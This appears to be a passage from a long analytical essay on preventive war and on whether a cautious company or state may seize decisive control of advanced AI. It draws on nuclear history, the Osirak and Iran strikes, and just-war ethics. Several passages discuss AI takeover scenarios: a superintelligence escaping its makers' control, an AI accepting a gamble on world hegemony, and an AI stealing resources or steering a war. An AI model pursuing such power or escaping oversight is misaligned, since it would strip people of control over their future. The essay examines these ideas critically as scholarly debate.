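The American government tried a milder version. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous atomic activity, inspect every country and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first, and controls set up afterwards. Both proposals ran into the commitment problem. Baruch's required Moscow to open its territory and give up its own programme while trusting Washington to disarm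 later, and the Soviet proposal required Washington to disarm while trusting Moscow to admit inspectors. In December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement the plan never took effect.

Some officials were ready to go further. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if any country other than a firm ally began to make atomic weapons, a truly realistic United States would destroy its capacity to make them. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *History and Strategy* (1991), found that such thinking was much more common in and around the government than people later remembered, and that it grew after the Soviet test, when officials started to see the American lead as an advantage that would shrink with time.

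The central puzzle of *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), by the political scientist George Quester, is why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that the monopoly was much weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and perhaps 50 in mid-1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Another is that American officials thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

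The fullest official argument against preventive war is in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper written in April 1950 by a group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department. NSC-68 called for a huge military build-up and described the Soviet Union as bent on dominating the world. But it judged that an atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Eurasia. It also argued that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that even victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the contest of ideas. In terms of the test above, NSC-68 doubted both s and h. It recommended a third option, which was to rearm and strengthen the country's alliances.

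In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. President Truman told the country the following week that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterrence might drive the country to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". If so, he wrote, leaders would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best available moment. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war. Even if a state's relative strength is not declining, it may attack because staying permanently on guard costs more than one attempt to remove the threat. A cautious actor has to count that burden as a reason against restraint, especially if staying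 on guard would gradually make its own society less open. Eisenhower's government had nonetheless rejected preventive war as policy by the end of 1954.

The decline Russell feared happened, but neither the nuclear war nor the Soviet world empire followed, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In hindsight, advocates of striking first overestimated what their rival could do with its new strength, since a Soviet bomb could deter an American attack but couldn't force Washington to accept Moscow's terms. But this is only one case, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that luck played some part. A defender of seizure can also fairly point out that a handful of bombs was never a decisive strategic advantage, though most of the advocates of 1946 didn't know how few bombs there were.

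### Osirak and Iran

Limited strikes on nuclear sites test acting first on a smaller scale. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor near Baghdad, because Israel's leaders expected Iraq to use it to make a bomb. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources to reassess the raid, which many people had long considered the model of a successful preventive strike, and found mixed effects. The attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite the programme's great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

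Before the raid, the Iraqi programme had been drifting and the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, according to the summary of her article in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein afterwards committed himself to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The 1991 Gulf War, which he brought on by invading Kuwait, stopped him. Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam might have sought a bomb anyway, and that without the delay he might have had one by 1991. Nobody can rule that out, but if a strike creates the programme it was meant to prevent, it has raised w, even if it also delayed a bomb.

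In a policy brief from the same year, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the effect of such attacks depends on how advanced the target is. A country with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. If a country is partway to producing its own nuclear fuel, an attack could either set its program back or speed it up. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has new reasons to want a deterrent, so an attack may speed it up. She gave Iran as an example of such a country. Her hypothesis rests on very few cases, since she counted only three clear examples of targeted attacks on nuclear infrastructure up to 2011.

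Iran has since become by far the largest test. Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign there on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined it. The allies had disagreed about how close Iran was to a weapon. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that American intelligence thought Iran would need a week or two to enrich the uranium and then at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon, while Israel's Mossad thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. The United States also judged that Iran was not actively building a weapon, and Iran denies ever having wanted one.

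The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to estimates in the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program* (2026), the time Iran would need to build a bomb rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 months. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, partly to stop it from getting a bomb. After two months of war, the American estimate had not changed, in part because American attacks had focused on conventional military targets.

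Some assessments are more favourable. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, puts the delay to the nuclear programme at three to five years, though he adds that the uranium is still there. The former UN inspector David Albright told Reuters that Israel's killing of leading nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. These judgements partly measure different things, because rebuilding an industry takes much longer than making one weapon from stored material.

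The main problem is Iran's enriched uranium. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Iran has not said what became of it, and has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into the bombed sites since, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The agency had also planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. It now does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that attacks could drive programmes underground and leave outsiders with a false sense of security. The first half of that warning fits the present situation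 fairly well, since inspectors can no longer see much of the programme. The American estimates from May give no sign that Iran has sped up, but outsiders would now find it harder to tell.

Iran's experience also creates conflicting incentives for other governments that might seek a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that Iran became less secure as it moved closer to a bomb between 2023 and 2025. Another government could conclude that it should stay far from the threshold, as a rising state might choose to do in Fearon's model, or that it should cross the threshold quickly and in secret.

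The fighting has not settled the dispute. The opening strikes of the 2026 war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. By early November talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports, ABC News reported in *Tehran's 'finger on the trigger,' Ghalibaf says amid negotiations* (2026). American analysts had concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). In late November President Trump said a deal was still possible but named another site, Pickaxe Mountain, as a target if the United States attacked again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes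 Iran again*.

A bombing raid leaves the rival in place with most of its knowledge and a new grievance, so the attacker faces the same commitment problem again when the rival rebuilds. The models of preventive war leave this out because, in them, war permanently settles who gets what and the loser never recovers. After a raid, the attacker can keep bombing, reach an agreement that it could perhaps have sought earlier, or try to control the country. A cautious company that disabled a rival's most dangerous AI system would have much the same choice, because the rival's engineers would still know how to build another.

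## What is the case for taking decisive control of advanced AI first?

A bombing raid only delays a rival, who can then rebuild. Some writers on advanced AI think the first holder of a sufficiently powerful system could escape this cycle, because its lead might grow until nobody could catch up or hit back. They differ widely over how much of that power anyone should seek. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, wants democracies to stay a year or two ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have argued that somebody may have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Nick Bostrom has analysed worldwide policing and a world under a single authority. Unlike Anthropic's proposal, these ideas involve power over everybody, at least for a time.

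### A lead of one or two years

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes two futures for the competition with China. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is widening. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind. Anthropic wants policymakers to "lock in" the larger lead, meaning to secure an advantage, not to make anyone's values permanent.

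Anthropic gives several reasons. The countries that build the most capable systems will shape the rules for using them, and Anthropic wants elected governments to do this. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could do that work instead. Armies could deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. Anthropic's example is its own Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. A close race would also make companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic expects talks with China about AI safety to go better if the United States is well ahead.

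To get this lead, Anthropic recommends tighter export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment. It wants action against *distillation attacks*, in which a company uses thousands of fake accounts to collect a rival model's outputs and copy its abilities. It also wants faster adoption of American AI at home and abroad. None of these measures is a seizure of power, and Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with a finish line after which one side has won for good.

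But the lead might not stay modest. Anthropic expects it to reinforce itself, since more chips allow more experiments and better models help build their successors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a version of the case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), predicting that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage. If he is right, a policy that aims for a two-year lead could produce military dominance that nobody voted for.

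The safety argument depends on the leader using some of its lead to be careful. That may not happen if American companies are racing each other. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, a few labs, all American, share the frontier. A two-year lead over a Chinese competitor gives a company little extra time to be careful if a domestic competitor is three months behind. The government could use the lead over China to regulate all the American labs, but export controls don't guarantee that it will. Anthropic would also gain commercially from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its claims, though not to dismiss them.

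### Amodei's limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already proposed a limit on how democracies should use such power. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that they should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

Democracies have safeguards against governments that turn the army or the intelligence services on their own people. Amodei worries that AI could let governments get around these safeguards because it needs so few people to operate it. A handful of officials could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He therefore rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but only under close scrutiny, because democracies may need them to defend themselves. His list of possible abusers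 puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, and it also includes AI companies.

Beyond keeping a lead, he wants democracies to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside, and he hopes for a coalition of democracies strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their repression. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that he condemns certain tools at home but accepts their use against foreign autocracies. A coalition that strong would impose a protective order on countries that never agreed to it.

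Amodei thinks weaker positions might not be safe. Nuclear deterrence could fail if AI helped an attacker find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. Other defences would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's. But each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader might get further and further ahead of everyone else.

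His claim that democracies need to predominate rests mainly on this runaway advantage. It would not occur if AI-driven research soon ran into diminishing returns, or if followers could cheaply copy the leader's work. There is some evidence of copying. Anthropic itself complains that Chinese companies have stayed close by distilling American models and using smuggled chips or chips in foreign data centres, although it expects better enforcement to hold them back.

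His limit works only if democracies stay accountable while they hold these tools, and he concedes that some of their safeguards are already eroding. He suggests new civil liberties laws, perhaps a constitutional amendment, and oversight by branches of government other than the executive. These measures would help citizens of the leading democracies but would give foreigners no say over how the coalition used its power.

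The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks such an adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely. Others who fear the race would rather slow it down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By autumn, Amodei was also calling for a slower pace.

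### One act that stops everyone else

Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently powerful AI to escape its makers' control and kill everyone, no matter which rival builds it.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. If all the large developers held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. It wouldn't help if the leader built only systems too weak to be dangerous, he argues, because that would not stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

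He concludes that while only one or a few developers have such a system, they must use it for a "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building a lethal one. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which companies train and run AI. He doesn't propose doing this, but uses it to show roughly how much power the act would need. He says all the pivotal acts he knows of are well outside what is politically acceptable.

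Yudkowsky also argues that there are no weak pivotal acts. People cannot stop every other developer today without superhuman help, because those developers do not want to be stopped and are about equally capable. The leader would therefore need a system that could do things its makers could not work out, so they could not rely on its weakness to keep it safe. Yudkowsky thinks that a milder project, such as using AI to improve public debate, would be welcome but would leave every dangerous lab running. Even destroying every chip factory might not count as a pivotal act, since somebody would eventually rebuild them.

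Most of *AGI Ruin* argues that nobody knows how to build such a system without losing control of it. If Yudkowsky is right, a cautious company that attempted a pivotal act would probably cause the catastrophe itself, so his case for a pivotal act is not a call for the most responsible company to hurry, though it can sound like one. He and Soares have since campaigned for an international ban on developing superintelligence, most prominently in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

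The case for a pivotal act depends on the claim that no agreement or ordinary enforcement could work. A founder who wants to impose an ideal society gains by winning, but a developer who loses control of its AI dies with everyone else. All sides would therefore be better off if nobody built the system, and Carlsmith thought coordination could in principle end this kind of race. Yudkowsky's doubts are practical. When he wrote, the leaders of some large developers openly scorned the danger, and he thought the materials were too widespread to control.

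He may be too pessimistic about the materials. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips, and Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If governments could track most advanced chips, they might be able to stop dangerous projects by using inspectors instead of a superhuman machine. But American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Better algorithms might also one day let a small, easily hidden cluster do the work of a large one, which would make inspection fail.

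A company would also have to deal with its own government. If it disabled the world's AI chips, the authorities could arrest its staff and take over its system. To avoid that, it would need either the government's support or enough power to defy it, and having that much power would go beyond stopping a few rival labs.

### Can one stop others without ruling them?

Many people object that a small group has no right to so much control over humanity's future. In a 2022 essay, Soares agreed that no small group should decide the future, but denied that the group should therefore do nothing. Ideally, a competent worldwide collaboration would manage the arrival of advanced AI. Since there isn't one, he wrote, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever happens to be at "ground zero".

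Soares argues that the group that takes control should not make its own moral opinions permanent, or those of its company, its country or even all of present-day humanity. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morality for all time. He wants the group to end the immediate danger first, and then pass the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral growth. Nobody would need to hurry by then. He rejects an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future, because that would also be a form of lock-in.

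His version of protective preemption distinguishes the power to prevent one kind of act from the power to decide how people live. An agency that can only forbid the training of dangerous AI has less power than one that also sets taxes, borders and school curricula.

In practice the two would be hard to separate. Suppose a company has shut down all large AI projects except its own. A hospital network asks to train a model that designs drugs, and an army asks for one that detects missiles. The company has to decide which projects are safe, and each permission makes somebody richer or stronger. It also has to monitor everyone who might cheat. Later it must judge when the danger has passed and which process should take over its power, and people with different values will disagree about both.

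Soares's argument requires that the group can later give up its power to stop others without bringing the danger back. If dangerous AI became easy to build again as soon as enforcement ended, the group would always have a good reason to keep that power. It could avoid this by building a narrow safeguard that worked without it, or by transferring enforcement to a body that other people controlled, but neither exists yet.

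Soares was optimistic about the people involved. He thought that anyone able to solve such a hard technical problem would have shown unusual competence and sanity, and that most people would, on reflection, want to leave room for their own values to improve. He also said that all the serious researchers he knew of were trying to avoid imposing their own values on the future. But researchers may not be in charge. Executives, investors and governments also have claims on the system, and whether power would improve or corrupt any of them is a separate question.

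### Policing a vulnerable world

A pivotal act is meant to deal with one technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if other inventions were just as dangerous. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

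His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Among eight billion people, that is more than 8,000, each able to destroy a city.

Bostrom says that we now live in a "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

- States cannot reliably catch every individual or small group that is preparing a serious crime.
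- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of this condition. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

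He argues that to be safe against black balls in general, the world would need both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Global governance would be necessary because some states might refuse to police their citizens and some weapons might give states a strong incentive to strike first.

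Bostrom also argues for acting early, because states can take decades to negotiate an agreement, while the warning before a disaster might last only days. The system for preventing it would therefore have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby. He adds that a well-intentioned surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if it prevented a worse one begun in a crisis. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower could provide the governance, if it were dominant enough to impose its plan on everyone in an emergency.

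That is as close as the paper comes to supporting a seizure of power, and Bostrom does not say whether the world should build any of this. He thinks the hypothesis is an open question, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He repeats his earlier warning about a world authority that goes bad, and he suggests starting with partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored firms provide DNA synthesis.

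The argument for total surveillance depends on a technology that is extremely destructive, cheap and impossible to control at any single point. Nuclear weapons were different because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. If other dangerous technologies have similar bottlenecks, or if defences keep up with them, targeted controls could be enough. If the hypothesis is true, it gives the world a reason to develop the ability to prevent such destruction. That reason favours a particular company or country only if nobody else could act in time.

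### From a lead to world domination

The most ambitious case comes from a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) on whether the leading AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A lead that hardly matters when progress is slow could become overwhelming if AI systems began to improve themselves very fast. Suppose one project is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 8,000 times.

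In his earlier note on singletons, Bostrom added that a singleton formed in this way might last forever if it had good enough surveillance and other security technology. He thinks civilisation will more likely than not end up under some kind of singleton. A cautious actor could conclude that somebody will dominate the world anyway, so it had better be somebody who wants to keep the future open.

Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, attributes American restraint during the atomic monopoly to human considerations, such as aversion to risk, that might not hold back a dominant AI. A participant in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of the same chapter, suggested that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of world hegemony and destruction, but that an AI concerned with the whole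 long-term future might accept it. People who care mostly about the very long run may also be tempted. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* adds that the leader would have a strong incentive to use a decisive advantage at once, and the runner-up would have a strong incentive to prevent that.

Paul Christiano, who also formulated the strategy-stealing assumption, doubted in the same discussion that a lead would become decisive without a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities. He argued that even if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and governments would probably confiscate its assets before it could conquer anyone. Leading AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so they would need a much smaller jump, but they would still have to avoid confiscation.

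Others in the group replied that an AI would not need to outproduce the world. It could steal resources, or advise one side in a war and be in charge when the war ended. They pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men, though large numbers of local allies and devastating diseases helped them.

The leader is therefore likely to dominate only if progress is abrupt enough to leave rivals and governments no time to respond. This is much less likely if progress is gradual, several projects accelerate together, or a state takes control early. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be only a year or two from building its successors without human help, so nobody can safely rule out abrupt progress.

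Even a cautious actor that expects a singleton could help create one by agreement instead of seizing power. Bostrom pointed out that a singleton created before anyone had a decisive lead could share the benefits more fairly than one created by the winner. Countries have a reason to agree on limits to the winner's power while they don't yet know who will win. Once one country pulls ahead, the others lose much of their bargaining power.

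## Could seizing power be a duty, or even permissible?

Even if a cautious actor finds that taking decisive control has the best expected result, it doesn't follow that the actor may take control, let alone that it must. A surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and using his organs, but almost everybody thinks the surgeon may not do it. A passer-by is allowed to run into a burning house to save a stranger, but few people would call it wrong to stay outside.

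Even if seizing power would have the best expected result, the actor must show that it is permitted, either because it would violate nobody's rights or because enough is at stake to override those rights. To show that it is also required, the actor must show that declining would be wrong, even though seizing power would require sacrifices and the actor might be mistaken. Only strict consequentialists can skip both steps, because they think everyone must always do whatever has the best expected result.

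In a variant of the earlier example, the cautious company has a six-month lead. Its directors believe that in six months the rival founder will have an AI system able to impose his ideal society everywhere, permanently. He has published his plan and is building the data centre, but he has never attacked anyone, and most of his employees joined to work on medicine. The directors' own system could already disable the rival's main computers, which would set him back by about a year, or take control of so many networks and weapons that no company or government could resist. The first option would be a limited strike, and only the second would be a seizure of power.

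### How close must the threat be?

The best-known legal test for using force before an attack comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels against the Canadian government. On the night of 29 December 1837, Canadian militia under British authority crossed the Niagara River and set fire to it. Probably one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that a state must show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and must do no more than that necessity required. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the standard, though the two governments never agreed on the facts.

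The *Caroline* raid was an odd source for a rule about striking first. The rebels had occupied a piece of Canadian territory weeks earlier and had already shelled the mainland, as Waxman (2018) points out in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*.

The directors clearly fail Webster's test because they have six months to deliberate and still have a choice of means, such as warning their government or offering the founder a deal.

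Some lawyers think this reading puts too much weight on timing. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), the retired military lawyer Thomas Oakley argues that the *Caroline* standard is about necessity, and that imminence is only one sign of it. He would allow force if the adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack or something equivalent, alternatives have failed or are impracticable, and competent intelligence shows that force is needed now. Intelligence might show this if the adversary will soon be too strong for anyone to stop.

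Oakley's version fits the directors' fears much better, since they worry about a closing window. But they have not yet tried the alternatives, and publishing a utopian plan and building a data centre probably do not amount to an armed attack. Oakley is also interpreting a right that belongs to states, and many lawyers would not grant it even to them. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan calls it uncontroversial that preventive war is illegal, and treats its morality as a separate question.

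The political theorist Michael Walzer proposed a looser moral test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). It requires a "sufficient threat", which consists of a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent a real danger, and a situation in which waiting, or doing anything except fighting, greatly increases the risk. Walzer thought Israel met this test when it attacked Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping and massed troops in Sinai.

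The founder's published plan is decent evidence of intent to injure, if we count permanent rule over people who never agreed to it as an injury. Waiting also increases the risk. His preparation is harder to judge, because every AI company trains powerful models, including the cautious one. The preparation would become a clear danger if he began to connect his system to weapons or police forces. Walzer's test might then permit the limited strike, if nothing short of force would work. Using the test to justify a seizure would be much harder, because a seizure would subjugate everybody to stop a danger that comes from one company.

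The founder can apply the same test to the directors. Once they have prepared to seize power, he can point to their intent, their preparations and a risk that grows while he waits. His evidence is arguably better than theirs, since they are six months ahead. The directors would answer that their threat is only a response to his. McMahan agrees that preventive force can be justified only against an unjust threat, but adds that people in most countries believe the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just.

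### If everyone may strike first

This symmetry is central to David Luban's objection, in *Preventive War* (2004), to any general permission for preventive war. Luban, a philosopher of law, asks what would happen if states mostly followed such a rule. If states could go to war whenever fighting now was better than fighting later, India and Pakistan could each justifiably attack the other, and either superpower could have justified a first strike during the Cold War.

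The rule would also apply where human judgement is least reliable, because leaders would have to guess what another government will want in several years, which that government may not yet know itself. The rule would create some of the danger it was meant to remove, since each rival would become more threatening once it was allowed to strike first. Luban stresses that these problems would arise even among leaders who acted in good faith. Less honest leaders would exaggerate threats to excuse wars they already wanted.

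A bad rule can do damage when many actors follow it at the same time, as well as when they follow it repeatedly. Luban's worry about frequent wars can therefore extend to seizing power, even though, as a defender of seizure could reply, somebody can take permanent control of the world only once. Suppose five laboratories each plan to seize power if they become convinced that a dangerous rival is about to, and each has a 10% chance of becoming convinced by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them seizes power in error is about 41%. The directors of one laboratory may trust their own judgement, but a rule that permits them to act also permits every other laboratory that considers itself cautious to do so.

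Luban allows one exception, for a likely victim of a "rogue state" with a violent ideology, a record of violence and growing military power, such as Hitler's Germany in the mid-1930s. An attack by such a state can count as imminent because it is very probable, even if years away. But he refuses to let small yearly risks add up to imminence. If a country has a 10% chance of attacking each year, the chance that it will attack at some point passes 80% within 16 years. Yet it probably has no intention of attacking now, and the high total mostly reflects possible later accidents and changes of mind.

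This is a serious problem for the broadest version of the selection argument, in which some unscrupulous actor is bound to win eventually but nobody can say who. The directors have a stronger case because they can name the founder and cite his plan. But he has no record of violence, so he doesn't fit Luban's exception well.

### Who has lost the right to be left alone?

McMahan thinks that defences of preventive war too often focus on the danger to the attacker and leave out what the people under attack have done. He calls people *liable* to attack if, because of their own conduct, attacking them would not wrong them, and he explains this with two cases.

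In the first case, an illness is about to paralyse you for a time, and an enemy has written a detailed plan to kill you while you are helpless. The police don't believe you, and you have nowhere to go. McMahan thinks you may kill him first, because his planning has made him liable to be killed. In the second, doctors find that a five-year-old has a rare combination of genes that makes him more than 99% likely to become a serial killer, whatever treatment he gets. Perhaps society may lock him up. But he has done nothing, so locking him up would wrong him even if it were justified, and society would owe him as normal and happy a life as it could provide.

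The founder resembles the enemy with the written plan, at least if he intends to use force, while his employees are closer to the child. In his *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures* (2007), McMahan imagines people in a similar position, soldiers who train on their base while their leaders secretly plan a war of aggression. He suggests that the soldiers might be liable because they chose to join an army and committed themselves to obey, though he doesn't find this answer entirely satisfactory. It works even less well for engineers, who can resign and never promised to fight. A strike that only disabled computers might be tolerable, since the engineers would lose only some work, but putting their lives at risk would be much harder to justify.

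One of McMahan's real-world examples shows how easily an attacker can be wrong about the facts. He thought there was a very strong case for Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, because Iraq seemed to want a bomb to use against Israel and because, he believed, the raid caused no casualties. In fact, it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Braut-Hegghammer later found that Iraq had no active weapons programme until the raid prompted one.

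A seizure would also impose the directors' rule on billions of bystanders. Nobody expects a schoolteacher in Peru to lock in anything, so she is even less liable than the child with the dangerous genes. The founder's guilt gives the directors no claim over her. They would have to argue that the stakes override her rights, and accept that they would still be wronging her.

They might say that she would consent if she understood the danger. For roughly this reason, a doctor may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die before waking. But the doctor may not presume the consent of a patient who is awake and able to refuse. Most of the people the directors would rule can also refuse, and six months is long enough to ask at least some of their governments.

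The philosopher Eric Schliesser makes a related complaint about longtermists, who consider improving the very long-run future a key moral priority. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a blog post about William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he objects that MacAskill and his movement claim the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. He adds that most of MacAskill's own examples of long-lasting value lock-in came about through conquest. In *On What we Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he grants that MacAskill proposes nothing illegal. But he argues that someone can want many values to survive without accepting deep moral disagreement, which includes tolerating people who are closed-minded or dislike moral experiments. He expects people to resist being forced into projects that offend their consciences.

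The complaint seems overstated as a criticism of MacAskill, who works by persuasion, since anyone who campaigns for a new law is also trying to shape other people's future. But it describes the directors exactly, because they really would be legislating for humanity after a seizure.

Their best reply is that restraint doesn't secure consent either. If the founder wins, he will rule the same people without asking them, and future generations can't consent to anything decided now. This is a good reason not to treat consent as an absolute requirement. Still, many people see a moral difference between failing to stop someone else from taking power and taking it yourself, and the directors would need a strong reason to override that difference.

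### When the stakes are enormous

Most people who believe in rights accept that a large enough disaster could override them. McMahan allows overriding them if the consequences of not acting would be disastrous from an impartial point of view. Walzer called such a case a "supreme emergency", and thought Britain could justify bombing German cities only while it had no other way to fight the Nazis. A tyranny over every later generation would be worse than almost anything in history, so a consequentialist can fairly ask why the directors should respect rights now if the founder will then abolish them for good.

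In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006), Dipert argues that a few preventive wars would be moral and that most objections to them are about what the attacker can know. McMahan partly agrees. He imagines an "intentionometer" that detects other people's intentions without error, and says it would profoundly change the morality of preventive defence. But even if the directors knew the founder's intentions perfectly, they would not know how they themselves would behave after years of unchecked power.

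The appeal to enormous stakes also permits too much. If an open future is worth a thousand trillion lives, then raising its probability by one in a million is worth a billion lives, enough to override nearly any right. The founder could use the same arithmetic if he believes the future will be wasted without his plan.

Higher stakes also don't make seizure better than the alternatives, because they raise the value of every measure that protects the future. If a coalition has better odds than a seizure when a million lives depend on the outcome, it still does when a trillion lives do. Enormous stakes can weaken the moral limits on seizure, but the directors still have to show that nothing milder would work as well.

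Walzer takes necessity seriously in another way, arguing in *Political Action* (1973) that politicians sometimes face a choice in which every course is wrong. He calls this problem *dirty hands*. One of his examples is a leader who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs hidden around a city. Walzer thinks this could be the right decision and still a terrible wrong to the prisoner. He thinks a good leader would feel guilty, and he treats the guilt as evidence that the leader is good enough for politics, in a passage quoted in Tillyris's *Dirty Hands and Suffering*. He later used the same idea in his account of supreme emergency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* notes.

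On this view, the directors could be right to seize power and still do a grave wrong to everyone they then ruled. It is more honest to admit that people can have a complaint even against a necessary act. But private guilt restrains no one, and Walzer wanted leaders with dirty hands to face some public penalty. He admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who kill for justice and accept execution for it. After a successful seizure, no court could punish the directors.

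### Asking first and answering afterwards

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose institutions that would make states answerable to others for using preventive force. They start from the basic rights of all people, whatever their country, and would permit such force only under agreed rules. A state that wanted to use force would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the UN Security Council. Afterwards, an impartial body would check whether the state's claims had been accurate and its force proportionate.

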